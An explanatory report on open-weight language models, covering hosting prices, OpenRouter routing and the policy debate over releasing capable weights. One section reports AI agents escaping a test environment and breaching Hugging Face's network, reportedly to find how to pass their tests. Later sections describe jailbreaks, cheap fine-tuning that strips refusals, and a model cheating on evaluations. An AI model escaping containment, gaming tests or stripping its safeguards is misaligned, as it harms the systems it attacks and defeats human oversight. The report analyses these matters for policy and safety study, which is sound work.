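# Open-weight language models and the price of inference: access, misuse and control

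## Open-weight models, hosts and routers

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A closed model's parameters are private, and customers can use it only through services that the developer controls or licenses. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

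A downloaded copy of an open-weight model runs without its developer's involvement, so any company with enough chips can run one and sell its output. Dozens of sellers, including the developer, may compete to offer the same model. The practice is recent. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) starts his timeline of the key open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. The timeline also includes DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026.

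### What "open" covers

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. In Lambert's usage, a model has open weights if its developer has released the trained weights, and is open source if the developer has also released the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model as well as use it. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, meets the stricter standard, but DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen do not. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data. Someone with only the weights can run, study and further train a model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

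Weights also come with a licence. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence and Qwen under Apache 2.0, both of which let anyone use, modify and sell the model. Other developers write their own terms, and Lambert sorts the usual conditions into revenue thresholds, branding rules and restrictions on use. Courts have not yet ruled on many of these terms.

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and avoids the term "open source".

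### Tokens, inference and hosts

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. It is measured in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens come to some 750,000 words. Sellers quote prices per million tokens and charge separately for input, the text given to a model, and output, the text it generates. Many charge much less for input the model has already processed, because they have kept the computed state of that text and need not compute it again. This technique is called prompt caching. Moonshot's own launch price for its Kimi K3 model was $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

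Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any given token, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It uses a design called mixture of experts. Most of the parameters belong to 896 separate blocks, the "experts", and a small component inside the model selects 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore needs under 4% of the parameters, but the machine must hold all of them ready because the next token may need different experts. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on a linked group of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing.

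Few people own such a machine. In principle, anyone can self-host, which means running downloaded weights on chips they own or rent, but most users of a model this size buy from a host, a company that runs the model on its own or rented chips and sells the output by the token. A developer that sells inference on its own model is a first-party host. Moonshot was the only host of Kimi K3 for the first eleven days, because it began selling the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It planned the same order for the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which went on sale on 23 October with the weights promised by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

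On the day the weights came out, OpenRouter already listed seven sellers of Kimi K3. By 5 October, the price tracker *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed 26 offers from 21 sellers, because several companies list more than one service, such as a standard and a faster one. Many of the sellers are specialist hosts, such as Fireworks, Together, Baseten and DeepInfra. DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Amazon, which sells through its Bedrock service, are general cloud companies.

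All of them sell the same model, but price, speed and numerical precision vary. Output prices ran from $9 to $22.50 per million tokens. Median speeds, where the tracker had them, ranged from 7 to 235 tokens a second. Some hosts listed a 4-bit version of the weights, some an 8-bit version, and some gave no figure. Storing parameters with fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory and money but can change what the model writes. However, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights in mind, so 4 bits is the model's native format.

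### The path of one request

A router takes requests through one account and one interface and passes each to one of many hosts. OpenRouter, founded in 2023, has the most detailed public figures of any router, and its documentation shows how a request is handled from start to finish. For example, a programmer might choose Kimi K3 as the model for a coding agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly, with tools such as a file editor, until a task is done.

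The programmer first opens an account and buys credits by card, Alipay or cryptocurrency. OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these credits as deposits, from which the company deducts the cost of each request. The account comes with an API key, a secret string that the agent attaches to every request so OpenRouter knows whom to charge.

The agent then sends the request, which contains the key, the name of the model, the text, and any conditions. The format is the same for every model on the service, so the agent can switch models by changing the name. On OpenRouter, a customer can use the conditions to require a certain quantization, set a maximum price, name the hosts to use or avoid, or accept only hosts with zero data retention, meaning hosts that do not store prompts or outputs.

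Now the router has to choose among the hosts that remain. By default it favours those without a significant outage in the past 30 seconds. Among the cheapest of these it draws one at random, with odds that depend on price. If host *i* charges *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that it gets the first attempt is

$$P(i) = \frac{1/p_i^2}{\sum_j 1/p_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over the hosts in the draw. OpenRouter's own example has three hosts that charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, and the $2 host has just had outages. The draw is then between the other two, with weights of 1 and 1/9, so the $1 host gets the first attempt nine times in ten. If it fails, the router tries the $3 host, and the unreliable $2 host comes last.

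Because requests are weighted by the inverse square of price, a host that charges half as much as a rival gets four times as many first attempts, and one that charges 10% less gets about 23% more. Slightly more expensive hosts still receive some requests, which spreads the load.

Customers can replace this rule by telling the router to try hosts in order of price, throughput (how many tokens they produce per second) or latency (how long they take to begin answering). This turns off the random draw. OpenRouter tracks each host's speed over a five-minute window, and a customer can ask it to prefer hosts that stay above a threshold, such as 50 tokens a second in nine requests out of ten. A host that misses the threshold moves to the end of the queue but remains available. If a customer sets a maximum price and no host meets it, however, the request fails.

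The chosen host's chips process the whole input, then produce the answer one token at a time, and the router can relay the tokens to the agent as they appear. If the host returns an error, the router automatically tries the next one. One customer's requests can therefore go to many hosts. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on computational biology, used two open-weight models through OpenRouter. Five hosts answered its requests to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, while Moonshot answered all its requests to Kimi K3.

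Finally, the host reports how many tokens it processed, and OpenRouter calculates the cost and deducts it from the credits. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the average agent request in October at 86,200 tokens, about 99% of them input. The input share is so high because an agent resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. At Moonshot's launch price for Kimi K3, a request of that size costs about 27 cents if none of the input is cached and about 6 cents if 90% is. An agent may make a hundred such requests in one session.

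OpenRouter adds nothing to the host's price but charges a fee when customers buy credits. According to an undated OpenRouter help page, the fee is 5.5%, with a minimum of $0.80. The 5.5% fee adds about a third of a cent to the 6-cent request. Customers who have an account with a host can use their own key. OpenRouter then charges them nothing on the first $25,000 of inference each month and 5% of the normal cost above that.

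Because the router charges a percentage of what customers spend, it earns less per token when tokens get cheaper. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated that OpenRouter's income per token had fallen by about 60% since March as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models, but growth in volume more than made up for the drop. He put July revenue at an annual rate of $140 million, which would imply close to $3 billion a year in customer spending if nearly all the revenue came from a fee of about 5%. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe reportedly agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, according to the company profile *OpenRouter* (Marks, 2026).

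### Who controls what

Six parties have a hand in the programmer's request, and each controls something different.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot AI | How it trains the model, whether and when it publishes the weights, and the licence |
| Distribution site | Hugging Face | Which weights it offers for download, and on what conditions |
| Host | Fireworks or another seller | The chips, the version of the model, the price, and any filters on input and output |
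| Router | OpenRouter | The customer's account and payment, which hosts it lists, and which one gets a request |
| Application | The coding agent | The instructions and tools around the model, and often the default model |
| User | The programmer | The task, the budget, and what happens to the answer |

A customer can skip the router and buy directly from a host. A company can also do its own routing with LiteLLM, free software that Marks describes as the self-hosted alternative to OpenRouter. It runs on the company's own server and sends requests to more than 100 models, and its users include Netflix and Adobe. A customer that runs the model itself needs neither an outside host nor a router. Once that customer has downloaded the model, the developer cannot switch off the copy and has no influence over it beyond what the licence can enforce.

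### How much traffic there is

OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over the same year, the number of hosts on the service rose from 78 to 131. The service offered 300 models to 5 million developers in December 2025, when Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied it in *State of AI*, and more than 500 models to over 8 million developers by August 2026, according to Marks.

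Open-weight models accounted for most of the growth. By OpenRouter's count, their share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on the service are Chinese, and those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data.

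Closed models still receive nearly three quarters of what customers spend on OpenRouter. Given the token shares, this means the average closed-model token costs about ten times as much as the average open-weight one.

Token counts also need careful interpretation. Agents sent 79% of the tokens in November, up from 19% a year before, but made only 21% of the requests. Much of the growth comes from agents rereading their own earlier work. OpenRouter labels keys as agents based on their behavior, such as the gap between requests and the use of tools, so a person may be closely supervising a key that counts as an agent.

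The 78% comes from router traffic and does not measure open-weight models' share of all AI use. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do so in the developer's own app, often on a monthly subscription, and many businesses buy closed models directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. None of that use passes through a router. Customers who choose a router are more likely than most to compare prices and change models often, which favours open weights. OpenRouter says that it "isn't the whole market", and the investor Tunguz, who follows its data, wrote that open models are still only a fraction of all inference.

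Even among routers, the figure varies. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models reached 56% of tokens in August 2026 on AI Gateway, a competing service from the web company Vercel. This was their first majority there.

Routers miss some open-weight use because customers can buy directly from hosts such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together. Amazon and Microsoft probably serve large amounts too, but Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, had not seen either company publish a breakdown by type of model. He calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Self-hosted use leaves no public record. Because of these gaps, OpenRouter's numbers are weak evidence about the wider market, though they are good evidence of what price-conscious developers choose when switching is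 easy.

### The leading models in December 2026

Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in the week to 7 December 2026 were open-weight. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, with 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine combined, and an earlier version second. The other six open-weight models were Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and its lighter version GLM 5.3 Flash, Tencent's Hy4 flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which OpenRouter offers free. The two closed models were Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in sixth. Amazon's Ergo and Z.ai's GLM 5.4 were new that week and already above a trillion tokens each.

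Open-weight models rank differently by use than by ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro had about a sixteenth of the leading DeepSeek model's traffic, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places it 93 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 177 days for Ergo.

Some people welcome this market because cheap models that anyone may run spread the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from controlling it. Others want developers to withhold the weights of the most capable models, or delay releasing them until defenders have had time to prepare, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Still others want to place duties on hosts and routers, whose accounts and chips most people use to reach the largest models.

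## The case for cheap and open inference

People welcome cheap, open models for different reasons. Lambert listed four groups in his Harvard lecture: investors and large companies with money at stake, scientists who want to study the models, people who fear a concentration of power, and people who believe, in the tradition of free software, that nobody should control such an important technology. He counts himself among the scientists.

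Some of the benefits these groups want come from low prices alone, so anyone who buys inference from a host gets them. The others require a copy of the weights on a machine the user controls, which few people can arrange for a model as large as Kimi K3.

### The letters of July 2026

The argument reached Washington within days of Kimi K3's launch. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration showed signs that it might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which American companies were adopting because they were cheaper and nearly as good as domestic ones.

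Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reported that nearly 200 startups sent letters on 22 July to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. They wrote through a new group, the Little Tech Association, and the signers included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models, and warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

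That is an untested forecast by companies that a ban would hurt. By September the government had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The damage would depend on what the startups could switch to. American open-weight models have improved since July, most recently with Amazon's Ergo, so a ban would probably hurt less now than it would have then.

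A second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July. Its signers include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with hosts such as Fireworks, Together and Baseten. Anthropic did not sign. The signers defend open weights in general and never mention China. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

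Many of the signers would profit from what they recommend. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, is sympathetic to openness but points out that Nvidia gains when training and deployment are spread across many companies, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Hosts gain too, since they would have little to sell without open weights. The arguments may still be right, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for them.

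### Cost and competition

The cost argument is that most work does not need the best model. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, on firms that use frontier models for everything: "Companies are chartering a jet to cross the street." Dheeraj Pandey, head of the business software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier models on the office tasks in DevRev's own benchmark.

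Neither remark measures money saved. On OpenRouter, the average closed-model token costs about ten times as much as the average open-weight one. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handled about a third of AI use and took 4% of the revenue, which implies a ratio of about 12. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites the same Mozilla report but puts the open share of tokens at 20%, which would lower the ratio to about six.

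A company that switched to open models would save less than any of these ratios suggests. Customers tend to keep their hardest work for closed models, so the two groups of tokens are used for different work, and a cheaper model may need more tokens to finish the same task.

Price also isn't what stops most developers who try open models and give up. In a survey that the research firm SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Half of the developers used both kinds. Larger companies were much more likely than smaller ones to have closed models in production, but hardly more likely to have open ones. Mozilla blames missing tools and support.

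Competition among hosts is easier to document. Kimi K3 had 21 sellers in October, and the highest output price was two and a half times the lowest. Open release also adds capacity. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing power. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had no capacity for.

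This gives a developer with few chips a commercial reason to publish its weights. Z.ai went further than Moonshot by releasing GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so a host of any size can sell access to it without paying Z.ai.

### A copy nobody can take back

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, mention the order as a sign of more regulation to come, but it also illustrates one of the strongest arguments for open weights. A foreign company that had built a product on Anthropic's models had no copy to fall back on, whereas a company that has downloaded an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 has one.

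In August a group of US senators similarly argued in a letter that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was pushing buyers towards Chinese open-weight models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

Developers can also restrict access without a government order. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to particular decisions than to who makes them. He wrote about a decision Anthropic later reversed: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He thinks most leaders of the frontier companies mean well but does not accept good intentions as a system of government.

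Downloaded weights also stay the same. A laboratory can repeat an experiment a year later on the same model, and a company can test a model once and know that no later update will alter it. Customers of a hosting service have less assurance, because the host may drop a model or change its quantization, but they can then move to another host or, in principle, run the weights themselves.

Self-hosting is also the most private option, because prompts stay on the user's own hardware. Using a host means sharing them with another company, and going through a router adds a second. This matters in the 47 countries that, by Mozilla's count, restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. A hospital that must keep its records in the country can't send them to a cheap host abroad, but it may be able to run an open-weight model on a local server.

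Closed services have security and privacy advantages that their critics often overlook. Mozilla itself lists security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and zero data retention among the things closed providers include by default. A small clinic with no engineers might get better privacy from a closed service under contract than from an open model it has set up badly.

### Languages and uses with no market

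Mozilla opens its report with three projects that no large company had much reason to build. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and its licence keeps the recordings under the control of the speakers' communities. In East Africa, farmers can check a cassava plant for disease with a phone camera, even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

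Mozilla's Mark Surman, writing in Fortune (2026), extends the argument to countries such as Canada and European Union members. He argues that open models let governments own the infrastructure they build on and let local developers make tools that reflect local needs.

These are good examples of local ownership, but they offer little evidence about the value of cheap tokens. The cassava model does not use a host, and the Māori project depends on recordings that no downloaded model could have supplied. The project's licence also protects the community by limiting what others may do with the recordings, rather than letting anyone use them for any purpose. The examples support public funding for small, specialised models at least as well as they support the release of very large ones.

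### Research that needs the weights

Researchers who study how a model works need to record the numbers it computes between input and output, change some of them, and observe how the answer changes. Others train a model further to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Hosts that sell tokens do not normally offer this kind of access, so the research argument is for open weights and has very little to do with price. Lambert's list of models used in such research includes several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

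Thinking Machines Lab, a company that released two open-weight models in 2026, calls safe open-weight models "public goods" because they let many people work on safety. But its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also warns that release is irreversible and proposes proceeding in stages.

For a full audit, researchers may need the data and code as well as the weights, as the Open Source Initiative argues. Fully open projects such as Pythia and OLMo provide all three. Much safety research can be done on models of their size, which are far smaller than frontier models, but a finding about a small model may not hold for a large one. People therefore disagree about how much safety research needs the largest models' weights to be public.

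### Hugging Face's defence

The best-documented use of an open model in defence comes from the distribution site Hugging Face. In July 2026 a system of AI agents broke into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The agents then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the intrusion.

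Staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, identify the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

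Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had escaped from a test environment and, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported, were looking for information on how to pass their tests. The episode suited advocates of openness well, because a closed developer's models had carried out the attack, closed models' safeguards had obstructed the investigation, and investigators had used a free Chinese model to do the work.

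Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI considers this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He points out that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week. In SaferAI's own tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Attackers have equal access to what made the model useful to the investigators.

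The case is strong evidence that poorly targeted safeguards can hinder defenders and that using a local model can avoid the problem. It is weaker evidence that defenders in general benefit more than attackers from open-weight models. Hugging Face already had chips and specialists, and GLM-5.2 helped to analyse the attack only after other tools had detected it. A closed provider could also solve much of the problem by relaxing its safeguards for vetted security teams. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises defenders to choose and test a local model before they need one.

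Other companies are building open tools specifically for defence. Cisco has released models that scan code for vulnerabilities, and Mistral has released a small model that screens text and images against written rules. Lambert publicly asked in October whether he had been wrong about open models and cyber risk.

### Who gains access

A low price helps only people who can already buy and use tokens. They need an internet connection, a payment method the seller accepts, enough skill to build something, and a model that works in their language. If a sentence takes three times as many tokens in one language as in another, it costs three times as much at the same price per token.

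Mozilla's survey gives some evidence of who has overcome these obstacles. Open models were most popular in China and East Asia, where 89% of developers used them. Closed models led only in Western Europe and South America. In the survey, Mozilla also asked roughly 1,400 developers what made open models hard to use.

| Region | High computing costs | Lack of specialised support | Security, privacy or compliance concerns | No major challenges |
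|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 28% | 31% | 39% | 5% |
| South America | 28% | 23% | 28% | 4% |
| Greater China | 29% | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| North America | 26% | 16% | 27% | 21% |
| Western Europe and Israel | 25% | 17% | 20% | 9% |

Developers everywhere have about equal trouble with computing costs. Support varies more by region, and developers in South Asia lack it almost twice as often as those in North America. Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences, since few developers in Western Europe report an easy time either.

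The survey supports the conclusion that open models have spread well beyond the United States and Europe. Cheap inference has plausibly reached poor people in poor countries too, but the survey cannot establish that. It covers developers, who have a computer and some training, and its regional results have no column for Africa, where Mozilla found its cassava farmers. The results are also not broken down by income, and "East Asia", one of the regions with the highest use, includes some rich countries.

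For those users, small models may matter more than cheap access to large ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly three quarters of downloads. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary laptop and, once downloaded, runs without an internet connection or payment. However, the download count overstates how much people use small models, because automated systems download them repeatedly.

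### Dependence on Chinese developers

Cheap open inference currently depends mostly on Chinese models. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones. In February, 70% of new derivatives (versions that other people had trained further) were built on Chinese models. Nearly all of those used Alibaba's Qwen, so the dependence is largely on one company.

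Senator Tom Cotton objected to this on 30 July, writing that he was worried about "American companies increasingly relying on Chinese AI models" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). Mozilla also regards the releases as deliberate industrial policy. According to UC Today's summary, Mozilla argues that a directive from China's State Council promotes open weights as a way to win users worldwide and reduce reliance on closed American platforms.

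The usual reply is that downloaded weights keep working. If Alibaba or the Chinese government changed its mind, existing copies of Qwen would still run, on chips that neither controls. In this respect, a downloaded Chinese model is safer than a rented American one, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June.

But the reply applies only to models people already have, and those soon become outdated. New models depend on developers who pay for expensive training and collect little of the revenue. Some developers are already asking for more in return. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, requires companies above a $10 billion threshold to pass a security review, and Moonshot has its own condition for larger hosts.

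The reply also doesn't address what may be hidden in the weights. Lambert, quoted by Willison in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, wrote that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. These companies know that a model on their own servers cannot send data back to its maker. They worry that it might insert backdoors into the code it writes, which nobody can rule out without the training data.

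Cotton wants to bar government contractors from using Chinese models, but in his letter he also urges the government to support an open American alternative, which he expects customers at home and abroad to prefer. Lambert, who has also campaigned for American open models, worked with Brand to compare each model's downloads with a target for its size. Their figures give Cotton's prediction some support. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

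## The case for withholding or delaying the most capable weights

People who want limits on open weights worry about the few models each year that could help someone do serious damage, above all by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Hardly any of them object to a model that spots cassava disease on a phone. The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

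The argument has four premises:

1. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them.
2. Monitoring, filters and account bans work only for someone who controls access to the model.
3. People who have the weights can remove a model's trained refusals.
4. Low prices then let many people use the dangerous ability on a large scale.

Release is permanent and monitoring requires control of access; both are facts about the technology. The claim about refusals applies to the methods developers have tried so far, and a better method could overturn it. What large numbers of people would do with cheap access is a forecast. The conclusion also depends on a second forecast, that the attackers who gain from a release would do more harm than the defenders who gain from it would prevent.

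### Why permanence matters

Closed models can be jailbroken too. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch their models for every customer at once. When Z.ai finds a vulnerability in an open-weight model, it can fix its own service and publish corrected weights, but anyone who has the old weights can keep using them.

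This asymmetry is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. A developer that holds weights back can still publish them next month, while one that has published them has no choice left to make. Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open its option value. Let *p* be the chance that publishing now is a serious mistake, *d* the chance that a period of waiting would reveal the mistake, *L* the loss it would cause, and *b* the benefit that users give up during the wait. Waiting pays if

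$$p \times d \times L > b$$

If *p* is 2% and *d* is one half, for example, the loss has to be more than 100 times the benefit. If nobody tests anything during a delay, *d* is close to zero, and the delay is useful only if defenders spend the time fixing their software. *L* covers only the harm that this release adds, so it is smaller if a comparable model is already public.

Closed developers also monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A developer can't do either for a copy running on someone else's machine. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training.

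The forecast about scale has looked more plausible since June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost, and that security researchers were worried about how cheap hacking ability was becoming. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that private agents could help criminals with many tasks at once, and that no single task holds most of them back. He pictures an attacker managing several teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them.

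### The launch of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* explained that the company had deliberately trained this ability by letting the model practise in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a well-funded group could have attempted similar training without waiting for Z.ai.

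Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's scores for its own model and for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. In these tests, an exploit is a working attack built on a software flaw.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming security flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
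| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. It also gained less from extra time: it completed 25 more tasks when given four more hours, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

During the two-week delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to the released weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying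 a release.

Z.ai presented the model as useful to defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once it released the weights.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. It also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter version, under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models best at exploits. Vonk (2026), a blogger who usually argues for running models locally, reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days.

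### What outside tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and placed it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. On a harder test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

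Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and considered too dangerous for general release. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

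Gaps of this size between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. The step from zero to 4%, which Anthropic interprets as crossing a threshold, could be due to chance almost as easily. The zeros do fit CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which had rated that model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6.

The same model therefore has ExploitBench results of 54% from Z.ai, 61% from CAISI and 12% from Anthropic. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored each attempt separately. The two assessments also agree more than their tone suggests, since a model four months behind the frontier would be expected to nearly match a five-month-old Mythos Preview.

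Anthropic found a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude on safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused most plainly harmful requests, but in simulated tests simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and none of them worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic's researchers also produced a version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The computing cost about $4,400, and they estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200.

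The best evidence for the premise about refusals comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer because it keeps its own weights closed and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that Anthropic wrote of a release "without meaningful safeguards", did not mention Z.ai's two-week wait, and ended by asking governments to test the model's successors. A Lawfare article cites a source close to the Trump administration who says leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

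Other testers' results support Anthropic on GLM-5.3's ability, though. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular set the model 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

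Irregular also found that some of the scores may partly reflect memory of training data. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so remembered code probably inflates scores on both sides of the comparison.

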